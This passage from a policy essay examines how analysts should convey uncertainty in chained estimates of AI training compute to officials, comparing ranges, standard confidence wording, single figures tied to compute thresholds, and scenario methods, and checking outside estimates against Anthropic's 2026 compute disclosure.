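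Confidence ratings are even harder to combine, because nobody can multiply "low" by "moderate". Suppose an analyst has low confidence in the two chip links of the specimen estimate, moderate confidence in the length of the run and the type of chip, and high confidence in utilisation. Giving the whole estimate its lowest link rating seems reasonable here. But if only utilisation were rated low, the same rule would make the whole estimate low-confidence because of a link that contributes 2% of the variance. Averaging the ratings can hide a weak link that contributes much of the variance behind four sound ones that contribute little. A sensible rule would weight each rating by the link's share of the variance, but an analyst who knows those shares could report the range instead.

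IPCC authors face a similar task in combining uncertainties of different kinds, which Jebeile and Drouet (2014) describe as difficult. The IPCC has a partial answer for cases where one finding depends on another. Mastrandrea and colleagues want authors to evaluate and report the certainty of the dependent finding separately, and to consider rating the cause and the effect independently. Applied to an AI forecast, this would give separate ratings for the chip count, the size of the run, algorithmic efficiency and the predicted capability. An official could then see which step was weakest, but would still have to work out how much that weakness affected the final date.

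### The specimen estimate in standard wording

An analyst who followed the American directive, and kept Kent's rule about "possible", might write:

> The company's training run is unlikely to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, but very likely exceeded 10^25 FLOP. We have low confidence in both judgements because we have no reliable count of the company's chips, and most of what we know about how many it owns, how many it used and for how long may come from one source. We also assume that it used only its own chips, but it may have rented others. Electricity records for the data centre would raise our confidence. If they showed that the run drew about 40 megawatts, twice what we expect, we would put the chance that it exceeded 10^26 FLOP at roughly even.

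The statement includes a warning about the shared source, but an official cannot tell from it how much a shared source would change the likelihoods. The table lists each scale's terms for the specimen's probabilities. It does not account for the IPCC's reluctance to state a likelihood when the evidence is weak.

| Judgement about the run | Errors | Chance | United States | United Kingdom | IPCC |
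|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded 10^26 FLOP | Independent | 27% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Exceeded 10^26 FLOP | Fully correlated | 38% | Unlikely | In the gap between "unlikely" and "realistic possibility" | About as likely as not |
| Exceeded 10^25 FLOP | Independent | 92% | Very likely | In the gap between "highly likely" and "almost certain" | Very likely |
| Exceeded 10^25 FLOP | Fully correlated | 75% | Likely | Likely | Likely |

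At the higher threshold, correlation between the errors doesn't change the American wording, because 27% and 38% both fall in the 20% to 45% band. At the lower threshold, the same correlation changes the wording from "very likely" to "likely". Whether an official learns that the links may share a source of error therefore depends on where the bands begin and end.

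## The case for a single figure

An official who reads that a run was "unlikely" to have exceeded 10^26 FLOP, or had a 27% chance of doing so, still has to decide whether to open an inquiry. People who favour a single figure would give the official the best estimate and keep the spread in the technical papers. In a VoxEU column, Charles Manski repeats a possibly apocryphal story in which an economist gave President Lyndon Johnson a forecast as a range and Johnson replied, "Ranges are for cattle. Give me a number."

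There are serious reasons to side with Johnson. A minister who hears six briefings in a day will probably take one number from each into the next meeting. A wide range also lets each side quote the end it likes. The specimen's 90% range runs from 8×10^24 to 3×10^26 FLOP. Someone who opposes an inquiry can accurately quote the low end, which is below both common compute thresholds, and someone who wants one can accurately quote the high end, which is three times the higher threshold. If the analyst gives only 5×10^25, they have to argue about whether that is the best estimate, which evidence can help settle. This works less well when two offices publish different single figures, because each side can then quote the office whose figure it prefers.

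### Budget scores

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has given Congress single-figure cost estimates for decades. By law it estimates the cost of nearly every bill that a full House or Senate committee approves. It gives a specific amount, generally from the middle of the distribution of likely outcomes over ten years, and Congress uses these amounts to enforce its budget rules (CBO, 2025). If a rule lets a committee spend $2 billion, an estimate of "between $1 billion and $4 billion" doesn't settle whether the bill complies. The office's director told the House Budget Committee that the office produces specific dollar amounts because the budget process relies on them (testimony summarised in CBO, 2018).

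Some of the amounts are based on little evidence. A 2020 bill would have given members of the armed forces longer to decide whether to pay into an education benefit. The office had little information and assumed that 75% would join. For a 2023 railway safety bill, it expected about 80 spills of hazardous materials a year at an average of $230,000 each, or about $18 million a year. It expected most spills to cost less than the average and a few to cost several times more.

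An average is the right single figure for a budget because Congress adds many estimates together, and an overestimate on one bill can offset an underestimate on another. Officials apply a compute threshold to each training run separately to decide whether that run is above or below it, so an overestimate for one run doesn't offset an underestimate for another.

Manski wants the office to publish a range with each score, but he accepts that accounts need single figures. The Census Bureau's population counts contain errors, yet the government has to use some number for each state when it allocates House seats and federal funds. Manski is less persuaded by the claim that people cannot cope with uncertainty, and he points out that clinical intolerance of uncertainty affects at most about 7% of people in their lifetimes. That is a weak reply to Johnson, though, because a busy official without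 that condition can still find a range useless.

### Compute thresholds

AI law also uses single figures. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks it poses to society, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models above it had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California used the same threshold in SB 53, its 2025 law on the developers of the most advanced models.

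*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the fullest defence of these thresholds. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk. None of these links is exact, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

Supporters defend a single compute threshold because regulators can use it early. A developer has to reserve and budget for tens of thousands of chips, so it can estimate a run's compute before training starts, when the model has no test scores or users. A cloud company can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a worse model. The threshold also spares small companies. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, the compute for a 10^25 FLOP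 run costs about $7 million and the compute for a 10^26 FLOP run costs about $70 million.

Because compute is a crude measure, they would attach only light duties to it. Regulators would use it as an "initial filter" to choose which models to look at, and the safeguards each developer needs would depend on tests of those models. EU law already treats online platforms this way, requiring those with 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they create. The AI Act also lets officials correct the filter in both directions. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer whose model is above the compute threshold may argue that it does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission may designate other models on different criteria.

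### Weighing the two mistakes

Suppose an analyst reports that the specimen run used "about 5×10^25 FLOP, below the 10^26 line". The best guess is below the line, but there is a 27% chance that the run was above it. Whether the official should act on that chance depends on how bad it would be to miss a run above the line, compared with raising a false alarm about one below it.

Suppose a miss, in which a dangerous model goes untested, costs $40 million, and a false alarm costs $10 million in unnecessary tests and legal work.

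| Official's choice | Cost if the run was above 10^26 (27% chance) | Cost if it was below (73% chance) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the run as below the line | $40 million | $0 | $10.8 million |
| Treat the run as above the line | $0 | $10 million | $7.3 million |

The official should treat the run as above the line, even though the best estimate is half that amount. Treating a run as above the line has the lower expected loss whenever the chance that it is above exceeds F ÷ (F + M), where F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a miss. Here the cutoff is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%.

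If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, an official should act when the chance that the true compute is above the line is more than 50%. The best estimate in this case is a median, so it is above the line exactly when that chance is more than 50%, and comparing it with the line gives the right answer. The comparison can give the wrong answer when one mistake is worse than the other. With a 27% chance, the official should act if a miss is more than 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm. If the errors in the specimen's links are fully correlated, the chance is 38% and the ratio needed falls to 1.6. An official who thinks a miss is ten times as bad should therefore act without waiting for anyone to work out the correlation, while one who thinks it is twice as bad needs to know the correlation first.

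An analyst who writes only "below the line" has decided for the official which mistake to risk, probably without knowing how much harm either would do. Heim and Koessler's argument also counts against that decision. If crossing the line triggers only a notification and some tests, a false alarm does little harm, and a run with a 27% chance of being above the line probably deserves a closer look.

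### Allowing for error in the rule

Supporters of single figures can argue that legislators should account for the uncertainty when they write the rule, so that officials do not have to do so in each case.

One way is to build in a margin of safety by setting the line below the level that causes concern. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow a factor of ten or so for improvements to a model after its main training run. A margin can also cover errors in the estimate. In the $40 million example, the official should act on any run with more than a 20% chance of exceeding 10^26. On a bell curve, this puts the cut-off for the best estimate 0.84 standard deviations below the line. With the specimen's standard deviation of 1.13 on the log scale, the cut-off is 10^26 ÷ e^(0.84 × 1.13), or 3.9×10^25. An official who knew only this cut-off and that the run used about 5×10^25 FLOP would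 correctly decide to act.

But the right margin depends on how uncertain the estimate is. If the 90% range were ±1.3x instead of ±6.4x, the same costs would put the cut-off at 8.7×10^25. No single margin suits both a developer with complete records and an outsider working from shipping data. A wide margin also brings in more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 81 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% range 45 to 148) and 165 above 10^25 (103 to 306). Lowering the cut-off from 10^26 to 10^25 would therefore roughly double the regulator's work.

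The law also does not rely on outsiders' estimates, because developers have to produce their own. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on the AI Act let developers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%, provided they document their assumptions and the uncertainty. One of the two suggested methods uses nearly the same formula as the specimen estimate, but the developer does not have to guess how many chips it owns or what share of them it used, the two links that account for 70% of the specimen's variance. If the company reported 5×10^25 FLOP, the true figure should be between 3.5×10^25 and 6.5×10^25, which is clearly above the EU's line and below California's. The 30% margin matters for the EU's line only when a developer reports between about 7.7×10^24 and 1.4×10^25 FLOP.

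The figure can still change with the definition of what counts. A developer who generates 100 private samples of synthetic training data and keeps the best 10 has to count the compute for all 100, but can leave out failed experiments. Heim and Koessler would have counted only the main training run, because later fine-tuning usually added about 1%. A year later, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), including Heim, reported in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre that newer methods, such as training on other models' output, have blurred the boundary between the main run and everything else. The choice of definition could therefore determine whether a model is above the threshold.

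A developer's records are also useful only if the developer shares them, and the specimen's company publishes nothing. Erben and colleagues suggest requiring developers to calculate their compute by two methods, so that regulators can compare the results, and investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. They doubt that regulators could verify everything without new legal powers or international agreements. If a company does not cooperate, officials still have to rely on a chained estimate made from outside. Even an estimate with a wide range may be good enough to decide whose records to ask for.

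Legislators can also revise the threshold. The Act requires the Commission to amend it when needed to keep up with the technology, though the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, still lists 10^25. Experts disagree about whether it should rise or fall. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10^26, with reviews twice a year, so that regulators can focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, considers a stricter scheme that would ban training above a threshold, and argues that this threshold would have to fall as algorithmic efficiency improved. If efficiency grows 3x a year, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 would take about 1.1×10^24 two years later. At 6x a year, it would take about 2.8×10^23.

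Much of this disagreement is about what the threshold is for. A regulator who wants to study the leading models has to raise it as training runs grow, while one who wants to catch every model with a certain dangerous capability has to lower it as methods improve. Reviewing the threshold more often will not help much until someone settles its purpose.

Regulators could instead tie the line to the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, whereas the number of new models above a fixed line grows each year. But developers often do not disclose their largest runs, so officials might have to set the legal line itself with a chained estimate. A developer planning a run could not be sure where the line would be when training finished, and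 would lose the advance notice that Heim and Koessler value.

An analyst who followed the single-figure approach would brief the specimen estimate in one sentence. The 27%, the possibility that the inputs share a source, and the assumption that the company used only its own chips would all go into a technical annex:

> The company's training run used about 5×10^25 FLOP, half the 10^26 threshold.

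## The case for scenarios instead of a headline estimate

The range, the standard wording and the single figure for the specimen run all assume that the company trained its model from scratch on its own chips. Some analysts think officials should not get a headline estimate when the chain is long and nobody is sure it has the right steps. These analysts would instead describe a few plausible cases, look for actions that make sense in all of them, and name the developments that should prompt a review.

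### Planning for several futures

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) takes this view of forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. RAND, an American policy research organisation, published the report. AI models drafted most of the text, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it.

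They found that expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models had all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. But nobody can check these methods against the outcome yet, because AGI has not arrived. They therefore advise officials to treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools". Defence planners similarly prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, because a crisis is plausible and would be serious.

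Sarma and colleagues sort experts into three camps that disagree about more than numbers. The first expects more compute to produce AGI as soon as the late 2020s or early 2030s. The second thinks AGI will require new ideas beyond current methods, and the third doubts that AI will transform the economy quickly even once it can do the work. Widening the range around a compute estimate does not represent the second camp, which disputes the link between compute and capability. Sarma and colleagues also rate the evidence, and their ratings drop at each step of the chain, from high for trends in compute to medium for the claim that more compute will keep improving models and low for specific dates.

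They then separate actions that make sense in every scenario from those that depend on when AGI arrives. The first group includes building technical expertise in government, the ability to test AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Strict safety rules in the near term make sense only if AGI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs makes sense only if it is not. An official who chooses either of these should state the assumed timeline and plan to revisit it.

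Sarma and colleagues suggest revisiting plans that assume a long wait if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, or if it automates more than half of AI research. They want these conditions to prompt a reassessment rather than an automatic response, because AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones without dramatic policy changes. The second condition would be hard to apply, since even METR, working inside Anthropic, could only guess how much of the company's acceleration came from AI.

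The actions meant to work in every scenario are also rather undemanding, since few people in any camp would oppose more expertise. They may still fail in some scenarios. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of these preparations will not be ready in time if AGI comes within a few years.

Scenarios can also change the advice that officials receive. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants work through an invented AI crisis that threatens American security or the economy. According to Sarma and colleagues, participants' recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Scenario writers therefore need to specify both.

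Sarma and colleagues also call for stress tests of compute-based models. These models shape expectations, but small teams built them and nobody has systematically replicated them. The paper's main example is Ajeya Cotra's *Biological Anchors* (2020), which uses comparisons with the human brain to estimate how much compute developers need to train transformative AI, and then estimates when they will be able to afford it. Modest changes to its biological estimates can move the date by decades. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to rebuild such models and vary the inputs, develop alternatives with a different structure, and compare the assumptions. They also want "red teams" to construct scenarios in which a forecast fails.

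### Robust decision making

Three other RAND researchers, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes, made this search for failure into a method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). A conventional analysis settles the probabilities first and then picks the policy with the best expected result. Robust decision making starts with the policies and asks when each would fail. It usually goes like this:

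1. Analysts list the candidate policies and everything uncertain that could affect them, including rival versions of the model.
2. They run the model hundreds or thousands of times with different combinations of assumptions, without claiming that any combination is likely.
3. For each run, they calculate each policy's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best policy for that run.
4. They search for the conditions that the high-regret runs have in common.
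5. They design a policy that avoids those failures, often one that changes course when certain signs appear, and test it in the same way.

Analysts wait until this point to ask how likely the remaining failure conditions are. Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the 21st century. Every fixed strategy did badly in some futures, but a strategy that set an environmental target and relaxed it if it proved too expensive did better.

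The specimen estimate gives a small example. As before, suppose an inquiry costs $10 million and prevents the full $100 million cost of missing a run above 10^26 FLOP. For simplicity, assume also that electricity records cost $1 million and reveal exactly how much compute the company itself used. The table gives each policy's regret, in millions of dollars, in three kinds of future.

| Policy | Run stayed below 10^26 | Company's own compute exceeded 10^26 | Total exceeded 10^26 only because the company started from another developer's model |
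|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Open an inquiry now | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Get the records, and open an inquiry if they show a run above 10^26 | 1 | 1 | 91 |

Waiting for the records does little harm in the first two scenarios but serious harm in the third, because the other developer trained its model at a different site, on a different electricity supply. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that this model took 8×10^25 FLOP and that the errors in the links are independent. An immediate inquiry is then better than waiting if there is more than about a 12% chance that the company started from the other developer's model. The analyst guessed 20%, but the official only has to decide whether the true chance is above 12%.

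Based on the fifth step, a better policy may be to get the records and also open an inquiry if there is evidence that the company built on another developer's model. If that evidence always appeared when a company had done so, this policy's regret would be only $1 million in all three futures. With the 20% guess, the policy still beats an immediate inquiry if the evidence appears in about half of such cases.

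The method still requires someone to choose the scenarios, and the table has no column for rented chips. The 12% also depends on the $100 million figure, which is a guess.

### The Bank of England's fan charts

The Bank of England has had to choose publicly between ranges and scenarios. Its inflation forecasts are also chained estimates, running from energy prices and interest rates through spending and wages to consumer prices. In the 1990s it began publishing them as fan charts, which show the forecast as shaded bands that widen over time. On the current charts, the Bank expects the outcome to fall inside the fan 90 times in 100. The Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), which sets interest rates, based the width on past forecast errors and then adjusted it by judgement. It also skewed the fan towards whichever risk its members thought greater.

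After large forecast errors in the early 2020s, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) recommended eliminating the charts. The committee's adjustments seemed to have little basis in data, so they gave a false sense of precision. The committee also didn't systematically allow for relationships between variables, although a change in the inflation chart should affect the unemployment chart. Doing this properly would take hundreds of simulations, which Bernanke thought impractical. That objection matters less for a compute estimate with only five links in its chain. Bernanke also found that the media rarely showed the charts.

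The Bank of England's central forecast depended on fixed assumptions that the committee did not always believe, and a fan chart could not fix that. In August 2022 the Bank forecast high inflation and a long recession, assuming that the government would do nothing about households' energy bills, although people generally expected it to help. Bernanke recommended regularly publishing alternative scenarios to show what would happen if an important assumption were wrong. He also suggested publishing the Bank's record of past errors. He proposed giving the central forecast less prominence but not abolishing it, so the review supports scenarios more as a supplement than as a replacement.

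The Bank of England promised to accept all twelve of the review's recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. It went further than Bernanke had advised when conflict in the Middle East drove up energy prices. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for April contained three scenarios and no central forecast. Inflation peaked a little above 3.5% in scenarios A and B and above 6% in scenario C. The MPC also said it would act more strongly against inflation if it saw signs that firms and workers were responding to higher energy prices with larger price and wage rises than it expected.

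The Bank of England has since brought back its central projection, and its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November presents two scenarios alongside it. Inflation at the end of 2027 is 4.0% in the central projection, 5.5% if energy prices rise sharply again, and 3.6% if demand weakens. The Bank applies simple interest-rate rules to each case and finds that rates would need to be materially higher in the first scenario than in the central projection, and lower later on in the second. This resembles robust decision making, but with three cases instead of thousands.

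The Bank has kept its fan charts but accepted Bernanke's criticism of the adjustments made to them. It now sets their width from past forecast errors alone, excluding those from the pandemic, and the MPC no longer tilts them.

### Rating how each number was made

Some numbers in a scenario have much better evidence behind them than others. In *Uncertainty and Quality in Science for Policy* (1990), the philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed a notation that shows the difference, called NUSAP for numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. For the specimen, the numeral is 5, the unit is 10^25 FLOP and the spread is ±6.4x. The assessment is a brief judgement of reliability, here "low". The pedigree describes how the analyst produced the number. Experts usually score it from 0 to 4 on questions such as whether the analyst measured the quantity or a stand-in for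 it, how good the data were, and whether anyone checked the result independently.

These are invented pedigree scores for the specimen's links, next to each link's share of the variance.

| Link | Share of the variance | Pedigree (0 to 4) | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips the company has | 35% | 1 | One informant, with no independent check |
| Share of them in the run | 35% | 0 | A guess that nobody has observed |
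| Length of the run | 14% | 1 | The same informant |
| Chip type and number format | 14% | 2 | Published chip speeds, but an assumed format |
| Utilisation | 2% | 3 | Typical figures from many other runs |

The links to worry about are those with both a large share of the variance and a low score, here the first two. The scores are opinions, though, and another team might give different ones.

Andrea Saltelli and colleagues gave broader advice in *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, published in *Nature* in June 2020, when governments were relying on Covid-19 models. They asked modellers to vary all their uncertain assumptions at once, including the equations, and to be open about how their own interests and choices shape the result. They also warned against adding detail for its own sake, because every new part of a model adds uncertainty. A forecaster who extends a compute estimate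 to a capability and then to a date adds several uncertain links to get an answer that sounds more useful. Precise-looking numbers can lead to decisions that the evidence does not support, so modellers should admit when they do not know.

An analyst who reports ranges could follow nearly all of this advice. The last point most strongly supports using scenarios, because the FLOP count sometimes depends on something nobody has found out.

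### The most vivid case

A reader who gets several cases without probabilities has to guess how likely each one is, and may settle on the most vivid. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, although the second outcome cannot happen without the first.

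After the Bank dropped its central forecast in April, MPC member Alan Taylor raised a related objection in *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026). He argued that scenarios cannot replace a forecast because staff have to build them by changing something in a baseline, and that if the Bank does not publish its baseline, commentators and markets will supply their own. He also passed on a warning from former MPC member Charles Goodhart that people shown an odd number of scenarios may mistake the middle one for the forecast.

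In April's scenario C, the staff set energy prices at roughly the 95th percentile implied by options markets, so traders saw only about a one-in-twenty chance of prices that high. Someone who remembered only "inflation above 6%" would have missed how unlikely traders thought those prices were. The scenario also combined the highest energy prices with the strongest response from wages and other prices. When Taylor plotted all nine combinations of three energy paths and three strengths of response, energy prices explained most of the difference in the first year, and the response mattered more in the second and third. The three published scenarios changed both together, so readers could not separate the effects. An analyst who wrote a "worst case" with more chips, a larger share of them and a longer run would create the same problem.

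Taylor proposes keeping the central forecast and adding guidance on how probable each scenario is. Supporters of robust decision making also use probabilities, but at the end, where they may need only a cutoff such as the 12% for the specimen. Both accept that scenarios still need numbers, but scenarios let readers see which assumption each number belongs to. Readers could not see the analyst's 20% guess about another developer's model in the specimen's combined 37% chance of a run above 10^26. Two separate cases keep the 20% visible, so an official can challenge it.

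### The specimen estimate as two cases

Two cases leave no middle one for readers to mistake for the forecast. An analyst who followed this approach, with Taylor's guidance on probability, might write:

> There are two plausible cases. In the first, the company trained its model from scratch on its own chips, probably with less than 10^26 FLOP. In the second, it started from another developer's model, and the combined total is probably above 10^26 FLOP. We think the first case is about four times as likely, but this is a judgement. In both cases we recommend testing the model for dangerous capabilities now. Electricity records showing that the run drew 40 megawatts or more should prompt a decision on whether to open an inquiry, as should evidence that the model derives from another developer's.

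## Outside estimates checked against later facts

The four views disagree partly about facts, namely whether published ranges contain the true value, how readers interpret them, and whether false precision does more harm than vagueness. The accuracy of ranges is hard to check for AI compute because companies keep the true figures secret, and smugglers have even stronger reasons for secrecy. But in late 2026 Anthropic revealed roughly how much compute its models had needed, and new evidence appeared about the chips reaching China.

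### What Anthropic disclosed

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Some of these models had pushed the frontier of capability, and many had taken far less than 10^26. He added that people usually overestimated the compute behind Anthropic's models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the 10^26 figure covers the later stages of training as well as the main run.

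In an essay the same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained that better algorithms had contributed more than compute to recent gains, and that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP. He still thought compute was perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards good answers.

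Outsiders had published much larger figures. Vladimir Nesov, who posts estimates of leading models' compute on LessWrong, had guessed 3×10^26 FLOP for the main run of Opus 4.x, a series of Claude models. For Mythos, a larger Claude model, Ryan Greenblatt speculated that Anthropic had used about 10^27 FLOP, judging by the company's total supply of compute. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes this guess and adds that it roughly matches the longer trend in training compute. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI*, a LessWrong post, also gave 10^27, based on the model's probable size.

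These were all single figures, though Nesov and Greenblatt presented theirs as guesses. It is also unclear how many were wrong. Anthropic did not list the models that took less than 10^26 FLOP, and Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out that Mythos and its successor Fable took more. The estimates of 10^27 for Mythos could still be right. But Nesov accepts that some Opus models were below 10^26, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, so 3×10^26 is too high for them.

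A range of ±3x around Nesov's figure, the width of Epoch AI's "Confident" grade, runs from 10^26 to 9×10^26 and would have excluded the true figure. A range of ±10x starts at 3×10^25 and would have included it unless Opus 4.x took less compute than that.

Widening the range fixes only part of the problem. If outsiders' errors were independent, about half their estimates would be too low. McCandlish and Kaplan describe errors that mostly went one way, which suggests a shared cause, and there are two possible causes in the methods. Greenblatt's method starts from all the compute a company has, so it requires an assumption about how much of that went into one run. Epoch AI's fallback method compares a model's test scores with those of other companies' models. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals.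 If so, comparing its models with theirs overestimates its compute. An estimator who has made this mistake should lower the central figure, because a symmetrical range around the wrong centre still gives an official the wrong best estimate.

### One estimate reworked link by link

Nesov replied to backslashN within hours of the disclosure with a revised estimate for Opus 4.x. The revision is a rare chance to see which links in the chain an experienced estimator changes when the answer turns out to be lower than estimated.

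The calculation uses the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. Like the calculation for Kimi K3, it counts only the active parameters, the ones the model uses for each token. It gets the number of tokens from an assumed ratio of tokens to active parameters. Developers have an incentive to balance a model's size against the amount of text, because training a large model on too little text, or a small one on too much, wastes compute. Nesov had assumed that the best ratio for a model like Opus was 120 tokens per active parameter. With the original guess of 650 billion active parameters, that gives 78 trillion tokens and 3×10^26 FLOP.

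| Quantity | Original guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format | 8 bits | 16 bits |
| Utilisation when serving customers | 60–70% | About 40% |
| Chips, in H100-equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Total FLOP by the rule of six | 3×10^26 | 7×10^25 |

The total falls by a factor of about four. Halving the tokens per parameter accounts for a factor of two, and the smaller model accounts for the remaining factor of about two. The model shrinks by a factor of only 1.4, but the calculation uses its size twice, once as the number of parameters and again to set the number of tokens, so any error in size is squared.

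Nesov partly inferred the model's size from what Anthropic charges. A larger model needs more chip time to answer a question, so the price and a plausible profit margin limit how large it can be. If the chips sustain only 40% of their peak speed when serving customers, the same price and margin imply a smaller model. Utilisation therefore matters far more in this chain than in the specimen estimate. Here it applies to serving customers instead of training, and any error it causes in the model's size is squared.

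Converting between FLOP and chip count depends on the number format. Chips before Nvidia's Rubin generation usually do 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Nesov had assumed that Anthropic trained in 8 bits, partly because Rubin's design favours it. A quarter of the FLOP, done in 16 bits instead of 8, needs half as many chips over the same period, so the chip count falls only from 50,000 to 25,000. Even if the count of 50,000 chips had been right, assuming 8-bit training when it was 16-bit would have overstated the FLOP by a factor of two.

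The revision doesn't count as a successful estimate, because Nesov chose the new values to fit the disclosure. Other combinations would fit too. For example, keeping 120 tokens per parameter and shrinking the model to about 320 billion active parameters gives almost the same total. Nesov considered a similar case, a model half the original size, and found that it would need utilisation of about 30%. The total is now better known than the links, so an analyst who uses one of the revised links for another company's model should treat it as a guess.

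It can also be hard to decide what counts as the training run. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI both keep training a model after releasing a version of it, so Opus 5.0 may be an earlier checkpoint of Opus 5.5. If so, an estimate for "Opus 5" could be accurate for one version and too low for the next.

### Capable models below the threshold

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which models trigger their main duties. McCandlish argues that this threshold alone misses capable models, and says that because of it the rules did not cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because an efficient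 developer has more models between the two thresholds. IT之家 reports that McCandlish also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

A lower threshold would make some outside estimates good enough to act on. Nesov's original and revised guesses fall on opposite sides of 10^26, but both are above 10^25, so a fourfold error would not have changed an official's decision. The specimen run has a 27% chance of exceeding 10^26 and a 92% chance of exceeding 10^25. Officials would then be unsure about developers whose runs are near 10^25, and there are probably more of these than developers near 10^26. The choice of threshold also depends on its purpose, which the disclosure does not settle.

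Proposals for international agreements face a harder problem, since some of them rely on monitoring large stocks of chips. backslashN cites Plan A, a proposal under which developers could safely publish better algorithms because monitors would watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, more clusters are large enough to need monitoring. Another commenter concluded that secret projects would be easier than Plan A had modelled, so a pause could not last as long.

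Nesov thought the conclusion depended on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took 3×10^26 FLOP and that better methods have since made compute three times as effective. A secret project would then still need 10^26 FLOP to match Fable 5.0, and more to match the current Fable 5.2. Because it rests on two guesses, this reply is another chained estimate, with the same weaknesses as the one that had just failed.

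The disclosure also tested the link between training and capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the main stage of training. Kaplan was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's record and proposed that developers use loss to set common limits. Kaplan considers loss a much better guide to capability than total compute, but it doesn't capture what reinforcement learning adds.

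Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but they scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Predicting capability from the main run alone would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. In November METR found that OpenAI's loss had been falling 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, with no similar acceleration in the index. A curve fitted in 2025 to relate loss to index scores would therefore now be wrong.

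Kaplan's charts include three models that Anthropic had not released. The strongest, from November, scored 186.3 on the index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the best public model. An outsider who judged Anthropic's capabilities by its public models would therefore underestimate them by 6.9 points, more than the gain from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1.

### A ceiling for Huawei

Officials also publish estimates without ranges. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who headed the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year. Nvidia was arguing at the time that export controls were giving the Chinese market to Huawei. Supporters of the controls could cite Kessler's figure as evidence that Huawei could not fill the gap and that the controls were working. Kessler also warned against a false sense of security, since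 China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

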